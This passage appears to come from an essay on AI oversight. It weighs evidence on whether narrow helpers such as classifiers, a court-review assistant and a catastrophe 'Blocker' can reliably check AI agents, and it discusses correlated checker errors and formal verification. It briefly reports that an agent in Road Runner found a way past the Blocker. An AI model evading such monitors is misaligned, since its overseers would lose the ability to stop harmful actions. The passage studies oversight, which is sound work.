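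The regress does not apply to every helper, because a helper need not have goals in the world or plan over years, and it may need to do only one thing well. *Confirmation bias* cites several examples in which feedback from small, specialised verifiers improved a strong language model in some respect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a narrow assistant for people who check whether debt claims meet the requirements for a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded. The assistant increased or maintained the reviewers' precision on every requirement and their recall on six out of seven. The reviewers sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes. Anthropic's command classifier, another narrow helper, caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

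Human Intervention RL offers evidence about how well such helpers work against a hostile agent. In Pong, the Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing them. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, an agent found a way past the Blocker. So a narrow helper can remain reliable when an agent works against it, at least if the harm is simple to recognise. The court assistant and the Blocker both had tasks that people could already do, so neither shows that a narrow helper can supply knowledge that no human has.

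Multiple checkers help more when they fail on different cases. Together, Anthropic's classifier and its human testers blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, slightly less than the roughly 90.5% they would have blocked if their errors had been independent. The errors of two AI helpers trained on similar data could overlap much more.

Formal verification would give the strongest assurance, because a small proof checker can confirm a result, so nobody has to trust the program that found it. For example, engineers could prove that a controller never lets a power line exceed 70% of its rated limit. That would enforce a fallback without another mentor, if the proof models the grid accurately and the engineers chose the right limit. None of the experiments above used a formally verified helper, so the evidence for narrow and separately tested helpers does not cover this case.
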